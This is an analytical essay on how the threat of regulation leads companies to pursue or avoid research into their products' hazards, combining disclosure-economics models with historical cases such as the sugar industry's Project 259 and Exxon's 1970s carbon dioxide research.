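# How the threat of regulation shapes which risks companies choose to research

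## Company risk research and the points where regulation bears on it

Companies study the harm that their own products and operations may do. For example, a chemical maker might test a new solvent on rats, and in the late 1970s Exxon began to study the carbon dioxide that its fuels add to the air. Such work is internal risk research, even when the company pays a university to do it. It matters outside the company because regulators, courts and customers often have little other evidence, and the company decides what to study.

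A company's choice of which risks to research depends partly on what it expects from government. Regulatory threat is a company's expectation that a new or tighter rule may be coming. This threat can lead a company to research a hazard so that it can argue about the rule or prepare for it. It can also lead a company to avoid researching the hazard, because a finding of harm would give the regulator a reason to act.

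### Why companies look, and why outsiders often cannot

Companies have ordinary reasons to look for harm. Fixing a defect before launch costs less than a recall, illness among workers disrupts production, and in many industries the law already requires tests before a sale. By the 1980s the larger American chemical firms had built up large staffs for this work. The National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986) cites a trade association survey, answered by about half the industry, in which the average firm employed 84 health and environmental specialists. One leading firm had 20 toxicologists in its laboratory and 30 industrial hygienists at its plants, probably more than most state governments had available. The book also describes companies as reluctant to let outsiders inspect how they manage hazards.

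Besides money, outside researchers lack access to some products and records. A university toxicologist can buy a can of paint and test it, but cannot test a product that is not yet on sale, and does not have the medical records of the workers who made it. The gap is wider for software, because only the company has the logs of what its users did. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the safety papers of five AI companies with those of six American universities, and recommended giving outside researchers more access to deployment data (records of how AI systems behave once people are using them).

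The company's privileged position also allows strategic ignorance, which is choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring duties, liability or regulation. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) describes ignorance as an asset that helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. She studied the US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed to claim they had known the least. Strategic ignorance is hard to prove because the absence of a study does not show whether the company feared the results or never thought of the question.

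### One study, five decisions

Suppose a firm sells a waterproofing spray for tents. Several workers on the filling line have developed a cough, and the firm's toxicologist suspects the solvent. A government agency has just announced that it is considering a limit on this solvent in household sprays, perhaps in two years. The firm now has five decisions to make, and the expected limit can change each of them.

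The firm must choose a question to study. If it expects no rule, the natural question is whether the solvent inflames the lungs. If it expects a limit, it may prefer to ask at what dose the damage begins, so that it can argue for a limit it can meet, or whether a substitute would work, in case it loses the argument. Both would be defensive research, which a company begins in order to influence an expected rule or prepare for it. The firm could instead fund a study of whether mould in damp tents makes campers cough. That would be diversionary research, which looks at other causes of a harm in order to draw attention away from the product. Real sponsors do make choices like these. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described an analysis in which Coca-Cola was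 much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. A company worried about sugar taxes would behave like that, but so would one simply protecting its sales.

The company's next decision is how to design the study. Suppose the solvent damages the lungs of one rat in twenty, and undosed rats never show this damage. A test on ten rats will find no damaged lungs about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). With fifty rats, the chance of missing the effect falls to about 8%. A firm that wants a clean result for the agency can choose the smaller test without falsifying anything, whereas a firm that expects the agency to reject small studies will pay for fifty rats. Rules on method can therefore remove the firm's choice of design while leaving its other decisions open. Bero reported that the methods of drug trials, such as blinding and randomisation, usually do not differ between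 industry and other sponsors, largely because regulators often prescribe them.

Suppose a company is testing a solvent, and six months into the study the early tissue slides suggest harm. The company has to decide whether to finish. It may be legally required to report evidence of harm to the regulator. If its lawyers believe that only a final report counts as evidence, it has a reason to stop, but if the regulator will assume the worst of any solvent that lacks full data, it has a reason to continue. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science. In four of the eight industries covered, it found evidence that companies had prevented risky research or had run it covertly so that they could hide or abandon it.

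The toxicologist also needs to know whether to tell the head of production, the board, the agency, or only the firm's lawyer. Telling only the lawyer may bring the study under legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients out of court and away from regulators. This choice matters more when a new rule is approaching, because the agency may later ask for any memo that went to the production department. But if only the lawyer is told, the people who could change the solvent may never read the result.

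Last, the firm decides whether to publish. It can use a reassuring result at the agency's hearing, and it may withhold an alarming one until the agency has voted. But if the firm has a substitute ready and its rivals do not, it gains from publishing an alarming result early, since a strict limit would hurt them more. Unpublished studies are fairly common outside this invented case. Bero and her colleagues examined 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain and found that seven had never been published.

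### Regulation, lawsuits and bad publicity

The tent-spray firm has to worry about a lawsuit from a worker or a newspaper story, as well as the agency. These pressures often come at the same time, but they affect research differently.

A regulator deals with a whole class of products and is mostly concerned with future harm. It needs evidence that a solvent, for example, does harm at the doses people breathe, and evidence from a university is as useful as evidence from the firm. A court considers particular injuries that have already happened, and its decision can depend heavily on what the firm knew and when. The firm's own study may therefore hurt its defense more than the same finding by an outsider, so its lawyers have reason to discourage the study even when no agency has shown any interest. Legg and her co-authors report that lawyers advised British American Tobacco not to do research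 in certain countries they considered helpful to plaintiffs, including Canada, Germany and Brazil. The lawyers' stated concern was where people could sue, so it would be wrong to attribute such advice to regulation.

Bad publicity can put pressure on a company even where no law applies. *Social license and environmental protection*, an article on the pulp and paper industry, uses the term "social license" for the constraints that society's expectations place on a company, whether or not those expectations are written into law. A study that nobody hears about does little damage to a firm that worries mainly about its reputation, so publicity most affects the firm's decisions about whom to tell and whether to publish. It can also lead a firm to commission research it would not otherwise have done, in order to be seen to care.

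Each pressure can set off the others. A newspaper story can lead to a hearing, the hearing can encourage lawsuits, and documents from the lawsuits can feed the next proposal for a rule. Distinguishing between the pressures still matters because they have different remedies. A safe harbour is a legal promise to reduce or waive penalties for those who look for problems and report them. If it covers only the regulator's fines, it will not help a firm that mainly fears a jury verdict.

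### How anyone knows what companies did

Meta-research, which compares large numbers of published studies, can show that company-funded work tends to favour the funder but, as Bero pointed out, not how that came about. To find out, researchers need internal memos, minutes and letters, which they mostly get from lawsuits. Under American law, each side may ask to see the other's internal papers before trial. The World Health Organization describes this procedure, called pre-trial discovery, as the origin of the tobacco documents. In 2002, the University of California, San Francisco set up a permanent public archive for them, now called *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*.

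The evidence from internal company documents is lopsided. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 health articles, published up to April 2011, that drew on such documents. Of these, 90% used tobacco documents, and 97% relied on litigation for their documents. Pharmaceutical companies came second, with 20 articles.

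Lawyers suing a company request documents that bear on their claim, and employees who leak usually choose documents that they think show wrongdoing. A study that a company finished, published and acted on gives people little reason to sue or leak. Archives built from these documents can therefore show that a practice occurred and how it worked, but not what share of companies engaged in it. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disinformation Playbook*, which catalogues corporate deception, says that only a small minority of companies engage in it.

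The bias may also make firms that nobody sued look better than they are. Legg and colleagues sorted corporate influence on science into 19 strategies and found evidence of all 19 in tobacco, 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, and only 10 in gambling. They warn against treating gambling's low count as evidence of good conduct, because lawsuits have not opened that industry's files. Even large archives are incomplete, because companies discard papers and lawyers withhold privileged ones.

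### Four tests of whether regulation was the cause

Suppose the documents do show that a company dropped a study. It remains to be shown that regulation was the reason. Four tests help:

1. Timing. The choice should follow a change in what the company expected from regulators, and should come before any rival cause.
2. Reasons stated at the time. People inside the company should have given regulation as a reason in documents that they did not write for the public.
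3. Differences between hazards within one firm. The company should have treated a hazard that faced a likely rule differently from a similar hazard that did not.
4. Differences between firms under different law. Companies with similar products should have chosen differently where the rules, or their exposure to an expected rule, differed.

A sugar industry study from the 1960s shows how much the tests on timing and stated reasons can establish. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses internal documents to reconstruct Project 259, a rat experiment at the University of Birmingham that the industry's research foundation funded from June 1968. By September 1969 the foundation had learned that sugar-fed rats differed from rats on a basic diet in a urinary enzyme that other scientists had associated with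 bladder cancer. In August 1970 the lead scientist reported a second result, which suggested that gut bacteria play a role in how sugar raises blood fats. The experiment needed about 12 more weeks of funding, but in September a foundation executive rated its value as "nil" and the foundation stopped paying for it.

The timing is consistent with a fear of regulation. Under a 1958 amendment to American food law, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds for taking it off the official list of foods generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, because rats had developed bladder tumours. Yet Kearns and colleagues quote no document in which anyone at the foundation gave regulation as the reason. The Sugar Association (2017), the industry's trade body, replied that the project was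 late and over budget and had run into a reorganisation of the foundation. The documents confirm the delay. The reorganisation is a weaker explanation, since the foundation had taken its new name in July 1968 and later extended the project's funding, though the review that rated the work "nil" was still part of the transition. Regulation is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the decision. The most useful missing evidence is whether the foundation extended funding for other late projects that had no bearing on cancer.

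The timing of a payment can also weaken the suspicion that it changed a study's conclusions. The same foundation had paid Harvard scientists for a review, published in 1967, that played down sugar's part in heart disease, and critics took this as proof that the industry had bought the conclusion. Johns and Oppenheimer give a different order of events in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). According to a summary from their side, CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the Harvard group had already finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The sugar industry then heard of these findings and paid the group to elaborate on them. On this account, the industry shaped what the public read by funding scientists who already held a convenient view, rather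 than by changing their minds.

Comparisons between firms are rarer and usually more persuasive. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on lower prices*, studied drug companies in the early 1990s, when health care reform in the United States raised the prospect of price regulation. They ranked firms by how vulnerable each was to such regulation. The more vulnerable firms were more likely to act to forestall it, most notably by coordinating on a specific percentage price increase in 1993. The study is about prices, not research, but it shows companies responding to a rule that had not been adopted.

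Comparisons across legal systems can miss the effect of regulation entirely when every firm faces, or expects, much the same law. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) examined 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and two American states. It found no consistent difference in water pollution between jurisdictions, even though American regulators had the harsher reputation. Pressure from neighbours and activists, along with managers' attitudes, did more to explain why some mills were cleaner than others. But the industry's discharge of organic pollutants per ton of pulp had fallen by 90% between 1959 and 1988, and the paper attributes much of the long-run improvement to rules that had tightened everywhere.

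## When a company gains by finding out: a worked model

A small calculation shows when the threat of regulation encourages research and when it discourages it. Suppose the tent-spray firm estimates a probability p that its solvent harms the lungs. A limit on the solvent would cost the firm R, and a conclusive test costs c. The law requires the firm to send the agency the result, whatever it is.

The firm now has to guess how the agency will react. Let q be the chance of regulation if the firm runs no test, q1 the chance after a bad result, and q0 the chance after a good one. Without a test the firm expects to lose qR. With a test it expects to lose the average over the two possible results, plus the price of the test. Leaving aside any benefit from fixing the solvent, the firm gains by testing when

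qR > p·q1·R + (1 − p)·q0·R + c

In the invented figures below, R is $100 million, c is $2 million and p is 0.3, and only the agency's threshold for acting changes. In case A, the agency needs proof of harm before it can act, so it will probably leave an untested solvent alone. In case B, it is ready to act on suspicion, perhaps because hospitals have reported a series of campers with coughs.

| | Case A: agency needs proof | Case B: agency ready to act |
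|---|---|---|
| Chance of regulation without a test (q) | 10% | 70% |
| Chance after a bad result (q1) | 80% | 90% |
| Chance after a good result (q0) | 2% | 10% |
| Expected cost without a test | $10m | $70m |
| Expected cost with a test | $24m + $1.4m + $2m = $27.4m | $27m + $7m + $2m = $36m |
| Cheaper choice | Stay ignorant | Test |

In case A the firm is already fairly safe from regulation. A good test result would lower the chance of regulation by only 8 percentage points, while a bad one would raise it by 70. In case B a good result would lower the chance by 60 points and a bad one would raise it by only 20, so the firm could gain much more from the test than it could lose.

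The sugar industry's foundation may have faced something like case A when it stopped paying for its rat experiment in 1970, though its motive is unproven. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that American law gives chemical makers a similar reason not to test.

### Choosing how much a test can reveal

The firm can also choose a test that reveals only part of the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this choice in general. In its model, a sender picks an investigation but cannot hide or alter the result, and a rational receiver sees the result and acts on it. Whether the sender gains depends on the shape of its payoff, plotted against the receiver's belief. The sender does best with no investigation if the curve is concave (shaped like a dome), and with one that reveals everything if the curve is convex (shaped like a bowl).

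Case A produces the dome because an agency that thinks the solvent is 30% likely to be harmful treats the firm almost as gently as one that is sure it is harmless. The firm therefore prefers to leave the agency in doubt. In case B, doubt hurts the firm nearly as much as proof of harm, which produces the bowl.

When a regulator acts only once its suspicion passes some threshold, as many do, a weak test can serve the firm better than a strong test or no test. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so 60% of defendants are convicted. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed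 the investigation and is still right to convict, because half the people it incriminates are guilty.

The same arithmetic applies to the tent-spray firm's choice between ten rats and fifty. Suppose the agency regulates any solvent that it thinks is more than 25% likely to be harmful. With no study, its estimate is 30%, so it regulates. A study of fifty rats would come out clean about 72% of the time. A study of ten rats would come out clean whenever the solvent is harmless, which is 70% of the time, and in 60% of the cases where it is harmful, for a total of 88%. After a clean ten-rat study, the chance of harm is still about 20%, but that is below the threshold, so the agency leaves the solvent alone even though it understands how weak the study was.

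In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who choose how to test their own goods and found that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. An agency can respond by raising the standard for a pass, which could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also considered a lobby that funds a study to influence a well-meaning politician. In their example, the lobby pays for either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how much its preferred policy changes with the facts. They acknowledged that this fits poorly with the common observation that industry-funded studies favour the industry. Their possible explanations include an audience that is not fully rational and sponsors who can distort results after the study is done.

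### Hiding a bad result

Case C uses the numbers of case A but lets the firm hide a bad result. If the agency does not know that the firm ran a test, its chance of acting stays at 10%. F is the expected penalty for hiding, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Testing now costs 0.3 × ($10 million + F) + $1.4 million + $2 million, or $6.4 million + 0.3F. Not testing costs $10 million, so testing is cheaper if F is below $12 million.

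Raising the penalty, F, above $12 million leads the firm to avoid the test rather than disclose bad results. A firm that already has a bad result expects to lose $80 million by reporting it and $10 million + F by hiding it, so it reports only if F is above $70 million. If F is between $12 million and $70 million, the firm would hide a bad result it found by accident. Above $70 million it would report the result, but it still has no reason to run the test. In case A, then, a penalty for concealment mostly discourages the firm from testing, unless something else makes the test worth running.

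Case C also assumes that the agency treats silence as innocent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why a rational audience might not. Suppose sellers offer closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and the law forbids lying but not silence. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down. In the end, buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty. Economists call this process unravelling.

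Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a similar game and gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. If the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something, the regulator's best policy is to assume the worst, and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. In case C, such an agency would treat silence like a bad result, with an 80% chance of regulation, so the firm would gain nothing by hiding.

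Both arguments require the audience to know that the firm has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but an agency often cannot tell whether a firm has tested its solvent. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this uncertainty. Each firm faces its own cost of learning how much harm its product does, and consumers cannot see whether it has done the research. Firms that get good results publish them, while firms that get bad results stay silent, and consumers cannot tell the silent firms that did the research from those that did not.

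Suppose 100 firms each have a 30% chance of a hazard, and half of them test and publish only good results. Thirty-five firms announce that they are safe, and 65 stay silent. Of the silent firms, 15 know that they have a hazard and another 15 have one without knowing it. A silent firm therefore has a 46% chance of having a hazard, so outsiders can't be sure which firms are hiding bad results. The 50 firms that never tested suffer too, because outsiders put their risk at 46% when it is still 30%. They would like to prove that they never found out, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify what a firm does not know. A government has a better chance of establishing this because it can use subpoenas and sworn testimony.

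Penalties for concealment can make a firm's silence more reassuring. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled firms that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. Because silence is more reassuring under this risk, the firms have less need to publish good news and publish less of it.

### Duties to disclose and the incentive to test

Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose lowers the value of a test to a firm, because the firm can no longer keep a bad result to itself, so fewer firms test. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better for society. Consumers learn about every known hazard when disclosure is mandatory, but firms run more tests and publish more good results when it is voluntary. The extra bad results stay hidden, so the case for voluntary disclosure rests on the safe products that consumers would otherwise have avoided.

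In their model, however, a test is always worth something to the firm, even under a duty to disclose, because the firm can adjust its price to the result. In Case A, even a free test would leave the firm $15.4 million worse off than not testing, because the agency's reaction to proof costs the firm more than any reassuring result can save it. Theories about consumers may therefore understate how strongly a duty to disclose discourages testing when the results go to a regulator.

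*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers the case where testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, since any seller could have tested, and this suspicion pushes sellers to test and publish. If sellers must publish all results, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who says nothing hasn't tested. Sellers can then avoid suspicion by not testing, so the duty to publish can leave buyers knowing less than they would without it.

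Less testing is not always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that makes a thing more valuable from information that only reveals in advance what it will be worth. He found that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* limits that conclusion to cases where buyer and seller start out equally informed. If the seller already knows something before investigating, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can do better. A company whose toxicologist already suspects that a solvent is harmful is closer to this case.

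### When fixing the hazard makes the test worthwhile

The firm can also learn from a test that it should change its solvent. Let V be what the firm saves by learning of a real hazard in time to act, after paying for the fix. These savings might come from avoiding recalls, compensation payments and lost customers. The firm saves V only if the hazard is real, which has a 30% chance. In case A, testing costs $17.4 million more than not testing, so V must exceed $58 million ($17.4 million divided by 0.3) for the firm to choose testing.

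The hurdle is much lower if the agency is lenient toward a hazard that the firm has reported and repaired, so the agency's leniency can matter as much as the engineering. If the fix merely pays for itself (V = 0), the firm will test when the chance of regulation after a repair is below 22%, compared with the 80% chance after a bad result in case A. If the fix costs $10 million more than it saves, the chance of regulation after a repair must be below 12%.

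A firm that can hide its result may also repair the solvent quietly. It then keeps V, and testing pays as long as the penalty for hiding is below $12 million + V. Its own customers are safer, but rivals that use the same solvent, and their customers, do not learn of the risk.

The form of liability also affects V. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so ignorance does not reduce what it owes, but learning of a risk early can. If a court instead punishes the firm for what it knew, testing may increase what it owes. Polinsky and Shavell found that voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, because consumers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is.

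### Regulators that choose and firms that compete

The calculations so far fix the agency's reactions in advance, but in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), the regulator chooses them. In the model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it may do. More investigation makes the public more likely to learn of the harm and the product less likely to succeed.

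The regulator can act only after launch. If it knows the harm, it may ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. Without that knowledge, it cannot impose a fine, but it can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits. The law sets the size of the fines, the power to ban without proof and the budget for investigations.

The three economists asked which legal powers would lead the regulator to the decisions that are best for consumers and the firm together. They found that the firm does no research on harm under any such powers. When the expected harm is modest, a regulator acting efficiently leaves an unstudied product on sale, so evidence could only bring the firm a fine, much as in case A. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the unstudied product. This resembles case B, except that the regulator investigates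 enough only if fines take the firm's whole profit, so the firm would earn nothing even if its research saved the product from a ban.

Lawmakers who want the firm to do research must therefore accept some worse decisions by the regulator. They can allow precautionary bans while limiting fines and the regulator's budget, so that the firm fears a ban but still has profits to protect. This works only if the expected harm exceeds the product's benefit to consumers, and even then the research may not be worth the worse decisions. In numerical examples where the product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm, the firm does no research under the best regime when expected harm is 1.49. At 1.65, the best regime permits precautionary bans, and the firm spends 38% of its resources on research. In an earlier version, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) advised regulators who find a technology hard to assess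 to ban it if its harm remains unknown, and to go easier on a firm that reveals harm.

The model's result that firms do no research depends on two strong assumptions, that all findings become public and that nobody can easily modify the product, as with asbestos or lead paint. A firm that could reformulate its product would often have some reason to investigate, even under an efficient regulator.

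Competition cuts each firm's research into harm further, because a firm that spends time on it may lose the market to a rival. In one of Figueroa and colleagues' examples, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on harm research. Two firms racing for the same market spend nothing on it if the outcome depends closely on how much each puts into development. If luck plays a large part, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one finds the harm rises to 52%.

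Sengupta (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Disclosure of Environmental Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion, using a model in which a duty to disclose findings about risk makes firms more willing to pay for them. In the model, two identical firms sell the same good, and each can pay a fixed sum to learn how likely its own production is to cause an environmental accident. Each can also spend money on prevention, and will owe compensation if damage appears.

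Disclosure increases the gain from research because the rival reacts to the result. A firm that learns its risk is low expects to pay less compensation, so it plans to produce more. If the rival knows this, it cuts its own output, and the first firm gains again. A bad result has the reverse effect, but on average the firm gains. According to the model's formulas, the gain from adjusting output is about 1.8 times as large with disclosure as without it. The higher output also increases expected environmental damage, so the disclosure duty leads to more pollution as well as more knowledge.

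Sengupta's result is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's because the research results reach a different audience. In the duopoly, no agency waits for proof, no customer leaves after a bad result, and the firm owes compensation for damage whether or not it investigated. A duty to disclose discourages research when the people who hear the results would punish bad news more than they reward good news.

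### Experiments on wilful ignorance

In the models, firms weigh expected costs. Laboratory experiments suggest that individuals also avoid unwelcome facts even when no penalty is at stake. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the classic design in 2007. As the website Big Think describes it, one participant chooses between $5 and $6 for themselves, and the choice also affects how much a second participant is paid. In the version that tests for ignorance, the first participant does not know whether taking $6 will hurt the second, but can find out for free before choosing.

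In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants declined to look at easily available information about how their choice would affect others. The option to remain ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Some of those who did not look may have been protecting their self-image, and others may not have cared enough to check.

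These figures are weak evidence of how often companies avoid research, and the 40% cannot serve as an estimate of the share of firms that would refuse to test a solvent. The participants were individuals making small choices for themselves, with no regulator, reporting duty or lawyer involved. A company's test costs money, takes months and requires the agreement of several people, some of whom may want the answer. Still, the experiments make it plausible that a manager might avoid a test for personal reasons even in case B, where the company as a whole would gain from it.

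### Which threats encourage research

A harsher rule strengthens whichever incentive the firm already has, to test or to avoid testing, so it does not by itself make research more likely. If the cost of regulation rises from $100 million to $1 billion, the firm's loss from testing in case A grows from $17.4 million to $156 million, and its gain in case B grows from $34 million to $358 million.

Whether the threat of regulation encourages or discourages testing depends on which of the agency's reactions it changes. In case A, the firm starts to test once the chance of regulation without a test passes 27.4%, provided the reactions to good and bad results stay the same. A credible threat to regulate on suspicion can raise the chance past that point. A promise to be stricter about proven hazards raises only the chance of regulation after a bad result, which gives the firm more reason not to test.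 Testing also becomes more attractive if a good result would reliably prevent regulation. If the agency intends to regulate whatever the test finds, the firm has no reason to pay for one, except perhaps to prepare a substitute.

A firm's decision to test also depends on how likely it thinks a hazard is. If the tent-spray firm privately thinks the chance is below about 8%, it will test even in case A, as long as the agency does not share its confidence. Regulators that wait for proof may therefore receive studies mainly of products whose makers expected good news. The hazards that worry companies most will be the least studied, unless the firm can fix them cheaply or expects the agency to act anyway. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company choosing which dangers to test for.

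Finally, a rule usually falls on a whole industry, so one firm's research can protect its rivals or expose them. Each firm may then wait for another to pay for the research. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms threatened with a disclosure rule. The firms mostly revealed just enough to prevent the rule, but in many cases one had to reveal more than the other, which gave both a reason to hold back. The model covers information that firms already have, but they face the same temptation when they have yet to pay for it. The paper cites American companies that disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to regulate. The improvement fell short, and further rules followed in 1996.

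## Research begun because a law seems likely: oil companies and climate

Henry Shaw led Exxon's early research on how carbon dioxide from burning fuels might warm the climate. His view of the energy industry's position was much like case B of the model, in which the government is ready to act on suspicion. In November 1979, in *Research in Atmospheric Science*, Shaw urged his manager to start "a very aggressive defensive program" of research because he thought legislation affecting Exxon's business would probably pass.

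Shaw's examples were two industries that worries about the ozone layer had caught unprepared. About a decade earlier, critics had said that supersonic airliners would damage the layer, which became a reason to halt their development. By 1979, Shaw wrote, scientists believed that the critics had been wrong, and a prepared aircraft industry could have shown this with data. The other example was Freon, a brand of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans. CFCs did seem to damage the ozone layer, and a ban on the sprays surprised the chemical makers. If they had seen the problem coming, they could have developed substitutes and given up Freon voluntarily, perhaps avoiding government intervention. Defensive research could therefore help a company whether the hazard turned out to be small or large.

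The memo is weaker evidence about carbon dioxide than its most quoted phrase suggests. Shaw listed the greenhouse effect as one of eight subjects, which also included acid rain, fine particles and ozone loss, and he did not say which would produce the legislation. He also wrote that Exxon was already committed to the greenhouse study. The memo explains why he wanted to expand the research, but only earlier documents can explain why Exxon started it.

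### How the carbon dioxide programme began

Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015), journalists at InsideClimate News, reconstructed the programme from internal papers and interviews. In July 1977 James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's top executives that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. In October Shaw learned at a meeting in Atlanta, organised by scientists and Carter administration officials, that the new Energy Department planned to give research laboratories about $9 million to study carbon dioxide. Part of Shaw's job was to find projects of national significance that could win federal money, so Exxon had a financial reason to enter the field as well as a political one.

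Shaw set out the case for the research in a December 1978 letter to Edward David, president of Exxon's research company (Exxon, 1978). He wrote that Exxon needed to know what the greenhouse effect might do to its business, and that it needed a team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Scientists, the government and Exxon's own managers would all have to respect this team. Shaw also expected the work to improve the company's public image, but he did not mention a coming law.

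Three months later, government policy was among the reasons given for Exxon's involvement. Exxon was seeking federal support, and Shaw, his assistant Edward Garvey and two Columbia University scientists prepared slides for an official at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). One of their four reasons was that good information would reduce "the business risk of inadequate government policy". The slides are weaker evidence of motive than a private memo would be, because the four wrote them for an official whose help they wanted.

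Garvey (2019) later gave Congress a similar account in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, and recalled hearing from Shaw, and possibly others, that Exxon did the research to earn a "place at the table" with scientists and policy makers. Garvey was remembering a conversation from forty years earlier, but Richard Werthamer, Shaw's boss in 1980–81, told Banerjee and her colleagues much the same. He said Shaw wanted people to seek Exxon's opinions on policy, rather than have the issue suddenly dumped on the company.

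### Earning a hearing with a tanker

Exxon had to study something that other scientists wanted to know. Two questions stood out at the Atlanta meeting: how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fuels rather than from cleared forests, and how fast the oceans could absorb it. Energy companies would bear less of the responsibility if forest clearing was a major source, and would have more time to adapt if the oceans absorbed the gas quickly. Exxon was thus choosing questions whose answers could help it, but they were also real gaps in the science.

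For the ocean question, the scientists planned to calculate the flow of carbon dioxide between air and sea as

flow = transfer coefficient × driving force

The driving force depends on the difference in carbon dioxide pressure between the air and the surface water. The transfer coefficient describes how easily the gas crosses the surface, which varies with wind and waves. Tankers on their normal routes would measure the driving force, and instruments on drilling ships would track radon, a natural radioactive gas, to estimate the coefficient. For the forest question, Shaw proposed to analyse carbon isotopes in about 100 bottles of old wine, since carbon from fossil fuels differs from carbon in living plants, but Exxon never carried out the study.

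In August 1979 Exxon began fitting instruments to the *Esso Atlantic*, one of the largest ships in the world, which sailed between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Because the ship crossed the equatorial ocean several times a year, Exxon could repeat measurements that research vessels made only occasionally. The company's engineers had to build a new gas analyser that could withstand conditions on board.

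The two Columbia scientists, Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi, agreed to take part only if they could publish the results, whatever they were. Exxon accepted this condition, which made any reassuring result more believable than one from a purely internal study.

Estimates of the programme's cost differ. In his 1978 letter, Shaw put the first phase at $0.5 million and the whole programme at $8 million through 1984. He expected the Energy Department to pay for the tanker measurements after the first year, but the government declined to join, and Exxon paid for them alone for several years. Garvey put spending at over $900,000 a year at its peak, while Banerjee and colleagues reported a budget of more than $1 million over three years. Even Garvey's figure was only about 0.3% of the research company's $300 million annual budget.

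Exxon soon got the government attention it wanted. In May 1979, before the tanker had collected any data, the head of the Energy Department's carbon dioxide programme wrote to Shaw that he hoped Exxon's work would be a model for other companies. Shaw became a regular member of government advisory groups. A 1985 Energy Department volume on future warming had 15 authors, and Brian Flannery, an Exxon climate modeller, was the only one representing industry. Exxon was present when officials and scientists discussed the evidence, but none of this shows that it changed the government's decisions.

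### Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute

While Exxon was building its own climate research programme, it advised the rest of the industry not to start one. *1979 Exxon Memo about API's CO2 Research Strategy*, an entry in the Climate Files online archive of industry documents, summarises comments by R. J. Campion of Exxon on a paper by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main American oil trade association. Exxon supported the API's conclusion that the industry should not begin research on the greenhouse effect "at this time". It also wanted the paper to state that the earth was in a natural cooling phase that would last until 1990, and that any warming from carbon dioxide would probably not be apparent before 2000.

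Climate Files' *1979 Exxon Memo about API's CO2 Effects Paper* covers another memo by Campion from the same year. Exxon had recommended that the API not treat carbon dioxide as a high priority, and Campion pointed to the company's own tanker study.

Defensive research can explain both positions. A joint study might have informed the government just as well, but it would have done less for Exxon's own reputation. Garvey recalled that the company wanted the tanker work to be something nobody else could easily contribute. In a 1981 report, the company boasted that no other firm appeared to be doing similar work in-house. An industry programme would also have cost Exxon money, and Exxon would have had to share the credit with its rivals.

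Campion may instead have thought that a joint programme was premature, or that it would draw attention to the problem. He may also have taken the issue less seriously than Shaw did, since people in a large company do not always agree. The archive's summaries give no reason for the recommendation, so the reputational motive remains a guess.

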